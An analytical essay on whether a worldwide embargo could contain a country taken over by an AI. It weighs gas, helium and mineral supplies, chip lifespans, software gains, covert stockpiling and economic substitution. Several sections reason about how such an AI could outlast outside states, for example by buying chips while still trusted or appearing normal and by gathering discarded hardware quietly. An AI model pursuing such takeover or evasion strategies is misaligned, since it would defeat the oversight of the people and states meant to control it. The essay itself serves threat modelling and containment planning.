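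Taiwan survived for months without its Qatari gas, even though it stores only enough gas for 11 days, because other sellers kept refilling the tanks. The 11 days would become a deadline only if nearly all sellers, including Australia and the United States, refused at once, or if a navy turned the tankers back. That is much harder to achieve than the storage figure suggests, but it is what an embargo on a captured country would aim to do.

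Taiwan's response to the war might make such an embargo easier. In October it announced that CPC would invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan project and buy 6 million tonnes of LNG a year from it, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). A gas-fired power station typically generates about 7.5 megawatt-hours from a tonne of LNG, so the deal could supply about 5 gigawatts, or roughly a sixth of Taiwan's electricity. The ships would cross the Pacific and avoid the Gulf, but the US government could stop them with a single order. If an AI captured the United States, however, Taiwan would lose its gas rather than the captured country.

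### Helium in the same war

Qatar extracts helium from the natural gas it processes, so the war interrupted both. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon during manufacture. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan said that another unreactive gas such as neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Few countries produce much helium. The world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly mineral report. The United States produced 81 million, Qatar 63 million, Russia 18 million, Algeria 11 million and China only 3 million. By April the war had removed an estimated 27 to 30 percent of world supply, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026).

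Asian chipmakers seemed vulnerable to a helium shortage. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, a customs group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. South Korea had bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar, according to Fortune (2026). The closure of the strait also stranded about 200 special helium containers. In Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, the consultant Phil Kornbluth compared the coming shortage to a tsunami still a thousand miles offshore.

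It had not reached the fabs by November, when the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had heard of no company closing a plant. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. SK Hynix had said early in the war that there was "almost no chance" of any effect on its production.

Recycling helped chipmakers make their helium last longer. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, and Samsung has a recovery system too. If a fab recovers a fraction *r* of its helium, it must replace only 1 − *r* of what it uses, so a stock that would last *S* weeks without recycling lasts *S*/(1 − *r*) weeks. One consultant told the New York Times that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, Tom's Hardware reports. If that means six weeks of total use,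 TSMC's recovery rate would make it last 30 to 60 weeks. Other experts thought that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix each had several months' worth in stock.

The chipmakers also found other sellers. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American exports in 2025 had been 38 million cubic metres, well short of Qatar's output, so some users elsewhere probably went without helium. Chipmakers could outbid many of them. In the United States, for example, balloons and other lifting uses take 17 percent of the helium, as much as chips, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres combined. One analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected that in a worse shortage chipmakers would protect their profitable AI chips and make fewer of the others, and a captured country would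 probably do the same.

During the war, buyers lost one large helium supplier but could still buy from others on an open market. Every supplier would refuse to sell to a captured Taiwan or South Korea, which would have to rely on recycled gas and whatever it had stored. Even without a formal embargo, it might struggle to find a friendly seller, because governments kept helium for themselves when it ran short. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Russia imposed temporary export controls in April. China, which produces little helium, temporarily banned exports in July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). By October, these restrictions were also reducing supplies to European buyers, according to *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026).

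The United States had no public helium reserve to release, because it finished selling its federal helium system to a private company in 2024. It added helium to its list of critical materials only in October 2026. If an AI captured the United States, the country would still have plenty of helium, since it is the largest producer.

### Scarce ore and scarce refining

A country can lack a mineral because it has no deposit or because it has no plant to purify the ore. An AI with enough engineers and machinery could fix only the second shortage, by building a refinery. Helium supply is limited mainly by geology, since most helium comes from a few natural gas fields. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no significant source of their own.

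Producers extract neon, krypton and xenon from ordinary air. The lasers in DUV lithography machines use neon, and some models also use krypton. According to Goodin, the United States imports 52 percent of the neon it consumes, 93 percent of the krypton and 98 percent of the xenon. It already separates air on a large scale to make argon, so a captured United States could probably learn to collect more of the rarer gases, though fitting the equipment would take time.

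The supply of **gallium** also depends on refining. AI processors are mostly silicon, but gallium compounds are used in the lasers that send data through optical fibre, as well as in radar and some power electronics. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 900 tonnes (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*). The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, but countries other than China recover almost none of it when they process the ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016.

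American users needed only 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025. At the end of the year they held 3.4 tonnes, enough for about 65 days. One plant in New York recycles scrap from chip manufacturing, but nobody in the country recovers gallium from old devices. The United States last produced primary gallium in 1987, and the government is now funding attempts to extract it from industrial waste and from the refining of other metals.

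China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. American imports of the metal still more than doubled in 2025, at an average price about 30 percent higher. Some of this gallium may have been recycled, but much of it presumably came from China through other countries, since little is produced elsewhere. A ban by a single supplier is easy to evade when a year's consumption fits on a lorry. To enforce a ban, a coalition would have to monitor every country that handles the metal.

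**Germanium** is scarcer in practice, and a similar Chinese ban had more effect. Manufacturers add it to the glass in optical fibres and use it in infrared lenses, satellite solar cells and some chips. Refiners get it mostly as a by-product of zinc, and also from some coal. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67 percent in 2025, to 7 tonnes, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Imports of germanium dioxide rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, so the total fell by only a quarter. The average price of the metal in Europe doubled.

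A mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate that contains germanium, and some of that concentrate goes to Canada for refining. If an AI captured the United States and Canada joined an embargo, the United States would still have the ore but would lose access to the Canadian refinery. American firms also recycle germanium from lens-making waste, optical-fibre waste and old military equipment, in quantities that Tolcin could not estimate.

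**Rare earths** are a group of 17 metals. Some are used to make strong magnets for robots and many precision motors, and cerium oxide, a rare-earth compound, polishes glass and wafers. China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025 (measured as oxides) and the United States 51,000 tonnes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. At the American rate of mining, US reserves of 1.9 million tonnes would last about 37 years. The metals are harder to separate from one another than to mine, and China does most of the world's separation. It banned exports of separation technology in 2023.

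China supplies 70 percent of American rare-earth imports, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. That figure may understate the dependence, because some of the compounds and metals that the United States buys from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia began as material from China, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). The heavy rare earths, which help magnets withstand high temperatures, are the hardest to replace, and the American government has no stockpile of them, according to USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). China tightened its export controls on heavy rare earths in April 2025, so other countries would have reason to worry about their own supplies if an AI captured China.

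**High-purity quartz** is the only mineral on this list for which the United States has the advantage. To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single crystal. Impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) reports that two companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, mine quartz that is more than 99.999 percent pure. *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Konvoy, puts their share of the quartz that chipmaking requires at 70 to 90 percent. Both companies closed in September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached, and the floods tore up more than 30 miles of the area's only railway. The feared halt in world chip production did not happen.

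In April 2025 China announced that it had found more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz. In early tests the quartz reached 99.995 to 99.998 percent purity, or 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 at Spruce Pine. Better processing might close the gap, since purity depends on processing as well as on the rock.

A captured country cut off from Spruce Pine could also use quartz crystal grown in a factory. Goodin notes that manufacturers seldom do this because the grown crystal costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with about $12 for the most expensive natural grades. An AI that needed wafers badly enough could pay that, but growing enough crystal would be harder, because the existing industry mostly makes small components for timing circuits.

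## How long a cut-off country could run on what it already has

The second premise, that a captured country's stocks will not last long, is much weaker for chips than for fuel, because a data centre can use the same chips for years while a power station uses up its gas as it runs. How well the AI managed without new chips would depend on how many the country already had, how quickly they failed, and how much more work better software could get out of them.

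### Where the world's AI chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

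The American lead is growing. In the first half of 2026 the United States took 78 percent of new AI compute, according to 何. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of its AI computing power, because many of China's chips are weaker models. Britain, Germany and Japan once led in supercomputing but now have only marginal roles in AI, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

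Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad. In an embargo, location would matter more than ownership, because other countries could seize or disconnect American-owned servers on their territory. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals for China. A captured China would lose access to that computing power as soon as the foreign providers closed the accounts.

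By these estimates, a captured United States would start with about 2.6 times as much AI compute as all outside states combined. A captured China would start with about a ninth as much as the states outside it, and any other country would start with much less.

### How long the chips would last

Estimates of an AI chip's life range from one year to ten, partly because some count the years until it breaks and others the years until it becomes obsolete. An obsolete chip still works, but its owner could earn more by giving its electricity and space to a newer model. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where power is scarce, an old but working chip can become uneconomical to run. A captured country would have few newer chips to install, so it would have little reason to retire the old ones unless it also ran short of electricity.

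The shortest estimates combine the two. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years. The physical part of this estimate relies on an unnamed Google architect, who said heavily used chips survive one or two years, and three at most. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the remark to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to quote a paid interview. Goedecke suspects that such interviews reward people for sounding certain.

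Experience with real machines suggests that chips last longer. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke reports that in its bottom cages, where the cold air entered, more than 95 percent of the processors were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90 percent had survived in the lowest positions of those cages and more than 60 percent in the highest. Titan's chips drew less power than today's, so they may have been under less strain. But the difference between positions shows how much cooling matters, and an AI that could not buy more chips would probably cool the ones it had well and run them gently.

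The processors in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are in use 85 to 94 percent of the time for five or six years, then do lighter work for several more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) assumes a total life of ten years for the processors, 20 for the cooling system and 25 for the power equipment. A captured country's buildings and electrical systems could therefore outlast its chips if someone maintained them.

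The most common figure for newer chips is an annual failure rate of 9 percent, from Meta's study of training its Llama model. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites it as evidence that AI processors fail more often than they used to. The figure appears to come from 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, in which faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every interruption had destroyed a different chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have been lost in a year at that rate.

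But many interruptions leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a smaller study of 256 chips, restarting could resolve 73 percent. Excluding these shares from Meta's 9 percent would leave an annual loss of roughly 2 to 7 percent. The shares cover failures of many kinds, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that 9 percent is too high for permanent losses.

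An AI chip's memory is more likely to fail than its processor. In a training job on about 32,000 chips, faults in high-bandwidth memory caused 22.9 percent of interruptions, while faulty processors caused 7.4 percent, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). *Leto* cites a study in which H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot simply replace it as they would in a desktop computer.

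Other evidence is less favourable to the captured country. IBM reported that 2 to 5 percent of its AI hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repairs at a cluster with about 2,000 AI chips were slow mainly because of the wait for outside servicing. At IBM's rates, a country that could repair nothing would lose 22 to 46 percent of its hardware each year. That is close to a worst case, since a captured country would still have its own technicians and could take working parts from broken machines.

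Most of the chips would also be fairly new when the embargo began. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, about nine tenths of that capacity is less than two years old.

### Four years without new chips

A simple calculation shows how these rates combine. It makes four assumptions:

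- 9 percent of the country's chips fail each year, and it cannot repair or replace any of them.
- Better software triples the useful work that each chip can do every year.
- Outside states double their hardware every year.
- Software improves equally fast on both sides.

The software assumption comes from the low end of a range in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

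| Years since cutoff | Chips still working | Useful work, compared with the start | Compute relative to outside states, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 2.7 | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 7.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 9% |
| 4 | 69% | 56 | 4% |

After four years, 0.91⁴ or 69 percent of the chips remain. Software has improved by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, so the remaining chips can do about 56 times the original work. Outside states have 2⁴ or 16 times as much hardware as they did at the start, so the ratio of the country's compute to theirs has fallen to 0.69/16, or about 4 percent of its starting value. Software does not affect this ratio because it improves equally on both sides.

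A cutoff therefore limits how a country compares with others far more than it limits what the country can do. An AI that could already design a pathogen or run an army when the embargo began could still do so four years later, and probably do it better.

The failure rate makes little difference. Software has to improve by only about 10 percent a year to make up for losing 9 percent of the chips. Even if 46 percent of the hardware failed each year, the worst case from IBM's figures, the country would be doing about seven times the original work after four years if its software tripled in efficiency every year.

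*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) offers a useful formula. In orbit, as under an embargo, chips are hard to replace. The paper treats breakdown and obsolescence as two rates that add together, so that compute relative to the newest hardware falls as

e^(−(λ + *g*)*t*)

where λ is the rate of permanent failure, *g* is the rate at which the newest hardware improves, and *t* is time. If *g* instead stands for the growth of outside hardware, the example above has λ = 0.09 and *g* = 0.69. The growth of outside hardware therefore contributes about seven times as much to the country's relative decline as its own broken chips do.

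Doubling every year is also slow by recent standards. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the country would keep only 1.5 percent of its starting ratio after four years. Capacity for running AI agents grew even faster, by 4.6 times, on an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Old chips would therefore fall behind fastest at running agents, which is the work an AI in control of a country would need most.

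The outcome also depends on how much compute the country starts with. In the example, a captured China would fall from about a ninth of the outside states' compute to about half a percent. A captured United States would start well ahead of the outside states, lose its lead after about 14 months, and have about a ninth of their compute after four years.

The American case is the least certain. Without American spare parts for their chipmaking tools, the outside states might be unable to double their hardware. But they could buy the new chips that now go to the United States, if they had enough data centres and electricity to run them. A captured Taiwan could slow them further.

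The last assumption may be the most fragile. If the captured AI were a better researcher than the outside states' systems, its software might improve sixfold each year while theirs tripled. Over four years, its software would improve 16 times as much as theirs, enough to cancel all the growth in outside hardware. Sixfold is still near the low end of the range that Barnett cites. Theft could narrow the software gap whichever side was ahead, since software is much easier to steal than a data centre.

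The range that Barnett cites describes how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability, so the 56-fold gain does not make an AI 56 times as intelligent. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but cheaper hardware and price competition probably explain part of that.

### Whether software can keep improving on the same chips

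The example assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate without new hardware. Researchers disagree about whether it would. AI research needs both ideas and experiments, and an AI working on a fixed stock of chips could produce far more ideas without being able to test them all.

Barnett thinks a model able to do AI research could rapidly advance the field "through inference alone", meaning by running models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett also argues that governments that wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as large training runs. If that is right, a country cut off only from new hardware could still advance its AI through research.

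One reason to expect a slowdown is that software has so far improved while hardware was also growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, breaks down an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It attributes most of the gain it could explain to the switch from an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. If future discoveries are similar, a country that cannot enlarge its training runs will gain less from them, and a tripling measured while hardware was growing quickly may not continue.

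In May 2026, Epoch AI made a related argument about the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to add compute faster than the world as a whole because other companies and uses still take much of the total. Within a few years, though, their growth may depend on how many new chips the world makes, which Epoch AI thinks could slow the improvement in their models' abilities. An embargoed country would be more limited than these companies because its compute would not grow at all.

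In their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated whether more research labour can make up for less compute, using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, it can. But when they assumed that experiments near the frontier need more compute as AI models grow, extra labour helped little without extra compute. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to decide between the two results.

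How far AI research could advance on the country's existing chips depends mainly on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If they are, an AI could test thousands of ideas with little compute and save its big training runs for the best ones. If many ideas work only at full scale, every serious test would take up a large part of the country's chips, and a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to become free.

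Even on the pessimistic view, progress would probably not stop on the day of the cutoff. A captured government could move chips from commercial services to research. If research had been using a tenth of the country's compute, its share could grow up to tenfold without any new chips. This would work only once, but it could keep research going at full speed during the early part of an embargo. If software efficiency tripled in the first year and then stopped improving, the surviving chips would still do about twice the original work after four years. If software never improved, they would do 69 percent of the original work.

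### Stockpiling before the capture is noticed

An AI that expected an embargo would try to buy what it needed beforehand. It might not have to hide its purchases if people still trusted it, as in the case Shulman described to Patel. Barnett warns that human governments might similarly stockpile chips before an international ban on advanced AI, or keep them in military data centres that no inspector may enter.

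China offers a recent example of how large such a stock could be. Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland (cited in Crawford 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*). Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. There is no sign that anyone meant the chips as a reserve against an embargo, but they were already on Chinese territory, so an embargo that began then could not have kept them out of Chinese data centres.

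The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, which Epoch AI uses as its unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore have added about 30 percent to that total.

Legal purchases can be larger still. According to IFP, an American think tank, a US rule on chip exports could allow China to buy up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make in a year. A captured country that still appeared normal could also buy chips legally.

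Outside states might not know how much compute the country had collected. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Trade records can reveal some shipments, but usually after the goods have arrived. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI did not publish its analysis of the mismatch until September 2026.

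Old chips would be easier to collect without attracting attention. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that the second-hand price of Nvidia's V100 had fallen 99.4 percent, to $60, by March 2026, and describes how engineers can link discarded V100s to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. These chips use more electricity than newer ones for the same work and would be a poor choice for training a frontier model. But a country with cheap power could use them for routine tasks and keep its best chips for research.

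A stockpile would do much more to keep the country running than to help it keep pace with other states. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 36,000 spares to stay at full strength for four years. Matching outside states that doubled their hardware every year would take 1.6 million chips by the end of the fourth year. Even if the AI doubled its fleet before the embargo, this would delay its decline relative to those states by less than 11 months.

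Spare parts for the equipment around the chips might be a better use of money than spare chips. A failed power supply, pump or network switch can stop a whole rack of working processors, and these parts are cheaper and attract less attention from export officials.

### Whether the machines would fail within months

Some people who doubt that an AI could survive a sudden takeover expect its machines to last only weeks or months. Power grids need constant balancing and repair, and modern factories depend on deliveries from thousands of firms. Without a working economy, they argue, the electricity would fail long before the chips did, leaving the AI no time to rebuild the industries it needed. AI Impacts makes a similar argument.

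Others reply that an AI could survive on very little. Solar panels can last for 30 years, and in a world without people an AI with a few robots could gather panels and processors from abandoned buildings. The robots could repair each other while the AI slowly rebuilt an industrial base. The disagreement depends partly on how much compute a capable AI needs. A few scavenged chips might be enough for a very efficient system, but an AI that needed a large data centre would also need something close to a working grid.

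Both sides have in mind an AI that has lost the human economy. An AI that controlled a whole country would still have the country's power engineers, electricians, lorry drivers and machine shops, so if a storm brought down a power line, a repair crew would fix it as usual. An existing data centre runs from week to week mostly on local labour and electricity.

Some imports could still run out within months, as Taiwan's gas would, but no similar shortage would stop data centres in the United States or China that soon.

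The prediction of rapid decay would be more plausible if the captured country lost its workforce. People might flee, strike or sabotage the grid, and an AI that killed them before it had enough robots would face the same problem as an isolated AI. Size also matters, because a captured Netherlands would have good technicians but would depend on imports for many of the pumps, switches and power supplies they install, while the United States and China could make more of these at home.

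## How much output is lost when one input stops

The third premise is that losing foreign goods would harm a captured country enough to matter. The harm from losing an import depends mostly on how easily producers can use something else instead. A country can therefore suffer badly without an import it spends almost nothing on, or suffer little after losing one that everyone considered vital. Economists have a standard way to calculate the harm.

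### From a share of costs to a loss of output

An input's share of costs is a good measure of how much output is lost when its supply falls very slightly. Firms in a competitive market buy an input until the last unit earns them about as much as it costs. If the input makes up 1 percent of costs, losing a hundredth of it therefore reduces output by about 0.01 percent. Larger cuts reduce output more per unit lost, because producers give up the least valuable uses first and then more valuable ones.

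How fast the damage grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*. When an input's price rises by 1 percent relative to other inputs, producers reduce their use of it relative to the others by *s* percent. If *s* is zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs four wheels for each car. The usual formula is

Y = [a·x^r + (1 − a)]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

where Y is output and x is the amount of the input still available, both as fractions of their levels before the cutoff, and a is the input's original share of costs. The formula assumes that the supply of everything else stays the same. When *s* is exactly 1, it simplifies to Y = x^a.

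Suppose an input makes up 1 percent of costs and half of it disappears. If *s* is 0.1, then *r* is −9, and 0.5 to the power of −9 is 512. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 512 + 0.99, or 6.11, and raising that to the power of −1/9 gives 0.82, so output falls by 18 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities and cuts.

| Elasticity *s* | Output lost when 20% of the input disappears | When 50% disappears | When 90% disappears |
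|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| Close to 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The loss ranges from 0.2 to 90 percent, even though the cost share is the same in every cell. A little flexibility greatly reduces the loss from a small cut but barely reduces the loss from a very large one. At *s* = 0.1, raising the cut from 20 to 50 percent makes the loss about 26 times as large.

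If the input disappears completely, the formula gives zero output for any *s* of 1 or less. This often overstates the loss, because producers may be able to switch to an inferior product that needs none of the missing input. The formula is therefore more reliable for partial cuts than for a total cutoff, which is the goal of an embargo.

Nobody can observe *s* directly, but spending gives some indication of it, because an input that is hard to replace becomes very expensive when supply is cut, and its share of spending jumps. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) estimates the change in output by averaging the input's share of national spending before and after the cut, then multiplying that average by the logarithm of the fraction still available. If gas imports fall by 30 percent and their share of spending rises from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, the change is 3 percent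 × ln(0.7), a loss of about 1 percent. Outside states could apply the same reasoning to smuggled goods. If smugglers could charge only a little more than the normal price for a part, its absence would probably be doing little harm.

### Why substitution gets easier with time

A missing input becomes easier to replace over time, a tendency economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but at least one German glassmaker made the switch when it had time to prepare. In the first days of a shortage, people can only ration what they have. Over months they can test other suppliers and change their recipes, and over years they can redesign products and replace the machines that needed the missing input.

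If *s* rose from 0.05 just after the cutoff to 0.5 two years later, losing half of a 1 percent input would reduce output by 36 percent at first and by 1 percent at the end of that period. A stockpile that lasted two years would let the country avoid the worst of the loss.

Substitution is also easier for a whole economy than for one factory. Even if no plant can change its methods, plants that need little of the scarce input can expand while the others shrink, and customers can buy different products. Moll and colleagues think this is why industry leaders tend to overestimate the damage from a cutoff. An engineer may be right that a plant will stop without gas but overestimate how much the country's output will fall.

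Even when an input can be replaced, supplies can run out before the substitute is ready. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes a near miss in 1988, when the American company Avtex, the only producer of the rayon fibres that the United States needed for its missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Other fibres could have replaced them, but certifying a substitute would have taken longer than the existing supply would have lasted. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open, but a captured country in the same position would have nobody to negotiate with.

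### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got 55 percent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by sea. In March, *What if?*, a paper by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, forecast that ending all Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. It used a model of 30 industries in 40 countries to check whether a shortage in one industry would spread to others. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

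Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Germany's GDP still grew by nearly 2 percent that year, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, according to Moll and colleagues, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in earlier years, with industry cutting its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Production of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20 percent, but total industrial output declined only slightly. Manufacturers further down the chain could import gas-intensive materials instead of buying them from German plants.

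The optimists' forecast was much closer to the actual outcome than their critics' were, though two of the forecasters also co-wrote the review that vindicates it. GDP also leaves out part of the loss. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that such forecasts assume a government leaves price signals and incentives in place, which many governments have failed to do.

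Germany lost 55 percent of its gas supply but had to cut its usual consumption by only about 20 percent, because other countries replaced much of the lost gas, partly with American gas that arrived through Dutch terminals. By the formula, with gas at 1 percent of costs and *s* at 0.1, a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 0.7 percent. Under the same assumptions, output would have fallen by about 25 percent if nobody had been willing to replace the lost gas. Imports of ammonia and other gas-intensive products would have stopped too. Germany's success is therefore good evidence about losing one supplier in an open market, but much weaker evidence about an embargo by all of them.

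### Japanese chemicals in South Korean fabs

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on its exports of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which fabs use to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic used in displays). An official of South Korea's chip industry association predicted that this would hurt the country's chipmakers because Japan would be hard to replace. A month later there was no noticeable effect on production in either country, according to The Japan News' *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling* (2019), although South Korean companies were stockpiling and looking for other suppliers.

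Japan required its companies to apply for a licence for each sale, where one licence had previously covered many, but it did not ban the exports. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimate that the change reduced Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 percent. They found no such fall in photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. Shilov (2019), in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*, reports that Japan began to allow three-year licences for photoresist again in December 2019.

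South Korea bought more of the restricted materials from Belgium, Taiwan and the United States. An earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023), found that South Korean firms' domestic production rose after the controls began. The controls may still have done some harm, because they also seem to have reduced South Korea's imports of the chipmaking machines that fabs use with these materials.

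South Korea lost nearly all of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but Japan had supplied only 32 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports in 2018, while China had supplied 63 percent. Those figures probably understate the dependence on Japan, because they combine different levels of purity and a fab cannot use every grade. Photoresist would have been much harder to replace, because 88 percent of South Korea's imports came from Japan, but those shipments continued. The dispute shows that chipmakers can replace a specialised chemical fairly quickly when other countries sell it, but not what South Korean fabs would have done without photoresist.

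### Ball bearings and the idea of an essential good

During the Second World War, Allied planners chose ball bearings as one of their targets because they thought German industry could not do without them. Nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine tool contained ball bearings, and about half of Germany's supply came from factories around the town of Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked the town in August 1943, and its output of bearings in September was 35 percent of what it had been before the raid. The Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers in a second raid in October, so they did not attack the town again for four months.

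The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945, reprinted 1987) reports that Germany used the time to move production to scattered sites, under an official with unlimited priority for workers and materials. The bombs had damaged buildings far more than the machine tools inside them. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on their large stocks. Production recovered fully by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found "no evidence" that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

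The economist Mancur Olson later explained why the planners had been wrong. *Economic warfare* (Harrison 2019), a VoxEU column, summarises his argument that only some uses of a good are essential, never the good itself. German manufacturers had put ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do, so when supplies fell they could save the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them. The planners' economic models assumed fixed proportions, in effect setting *s* to zero, so they were bound to predict disaster.

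Olson made the same point about food. Before the war, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat, fats and sugar. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their early wartime rate, yet the average person ate about as many calories as before. People ate more bread and potatoes and less fruit, fish and sugar, and farmers ploughed up grassland to grow crops.

But Olson thought some embargoes could succeed. He expected substitution to work mainly in rich economies, where goods have many unimportant uses, and when the enemy cuts off only part of the supply. In Germany's synthetic oil industry, substitution fell short of what both Olson and the industry's managers had hoped. Oil was scarce throughout the war, and the synthetic plants, which made fuel mainly from coal, were already a substitute for natural oil. They were also too large and complicated to scatter. When workers repaired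 a plant, the bombers came back. They attacked the largest plant, Leuna, 22 times, and its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

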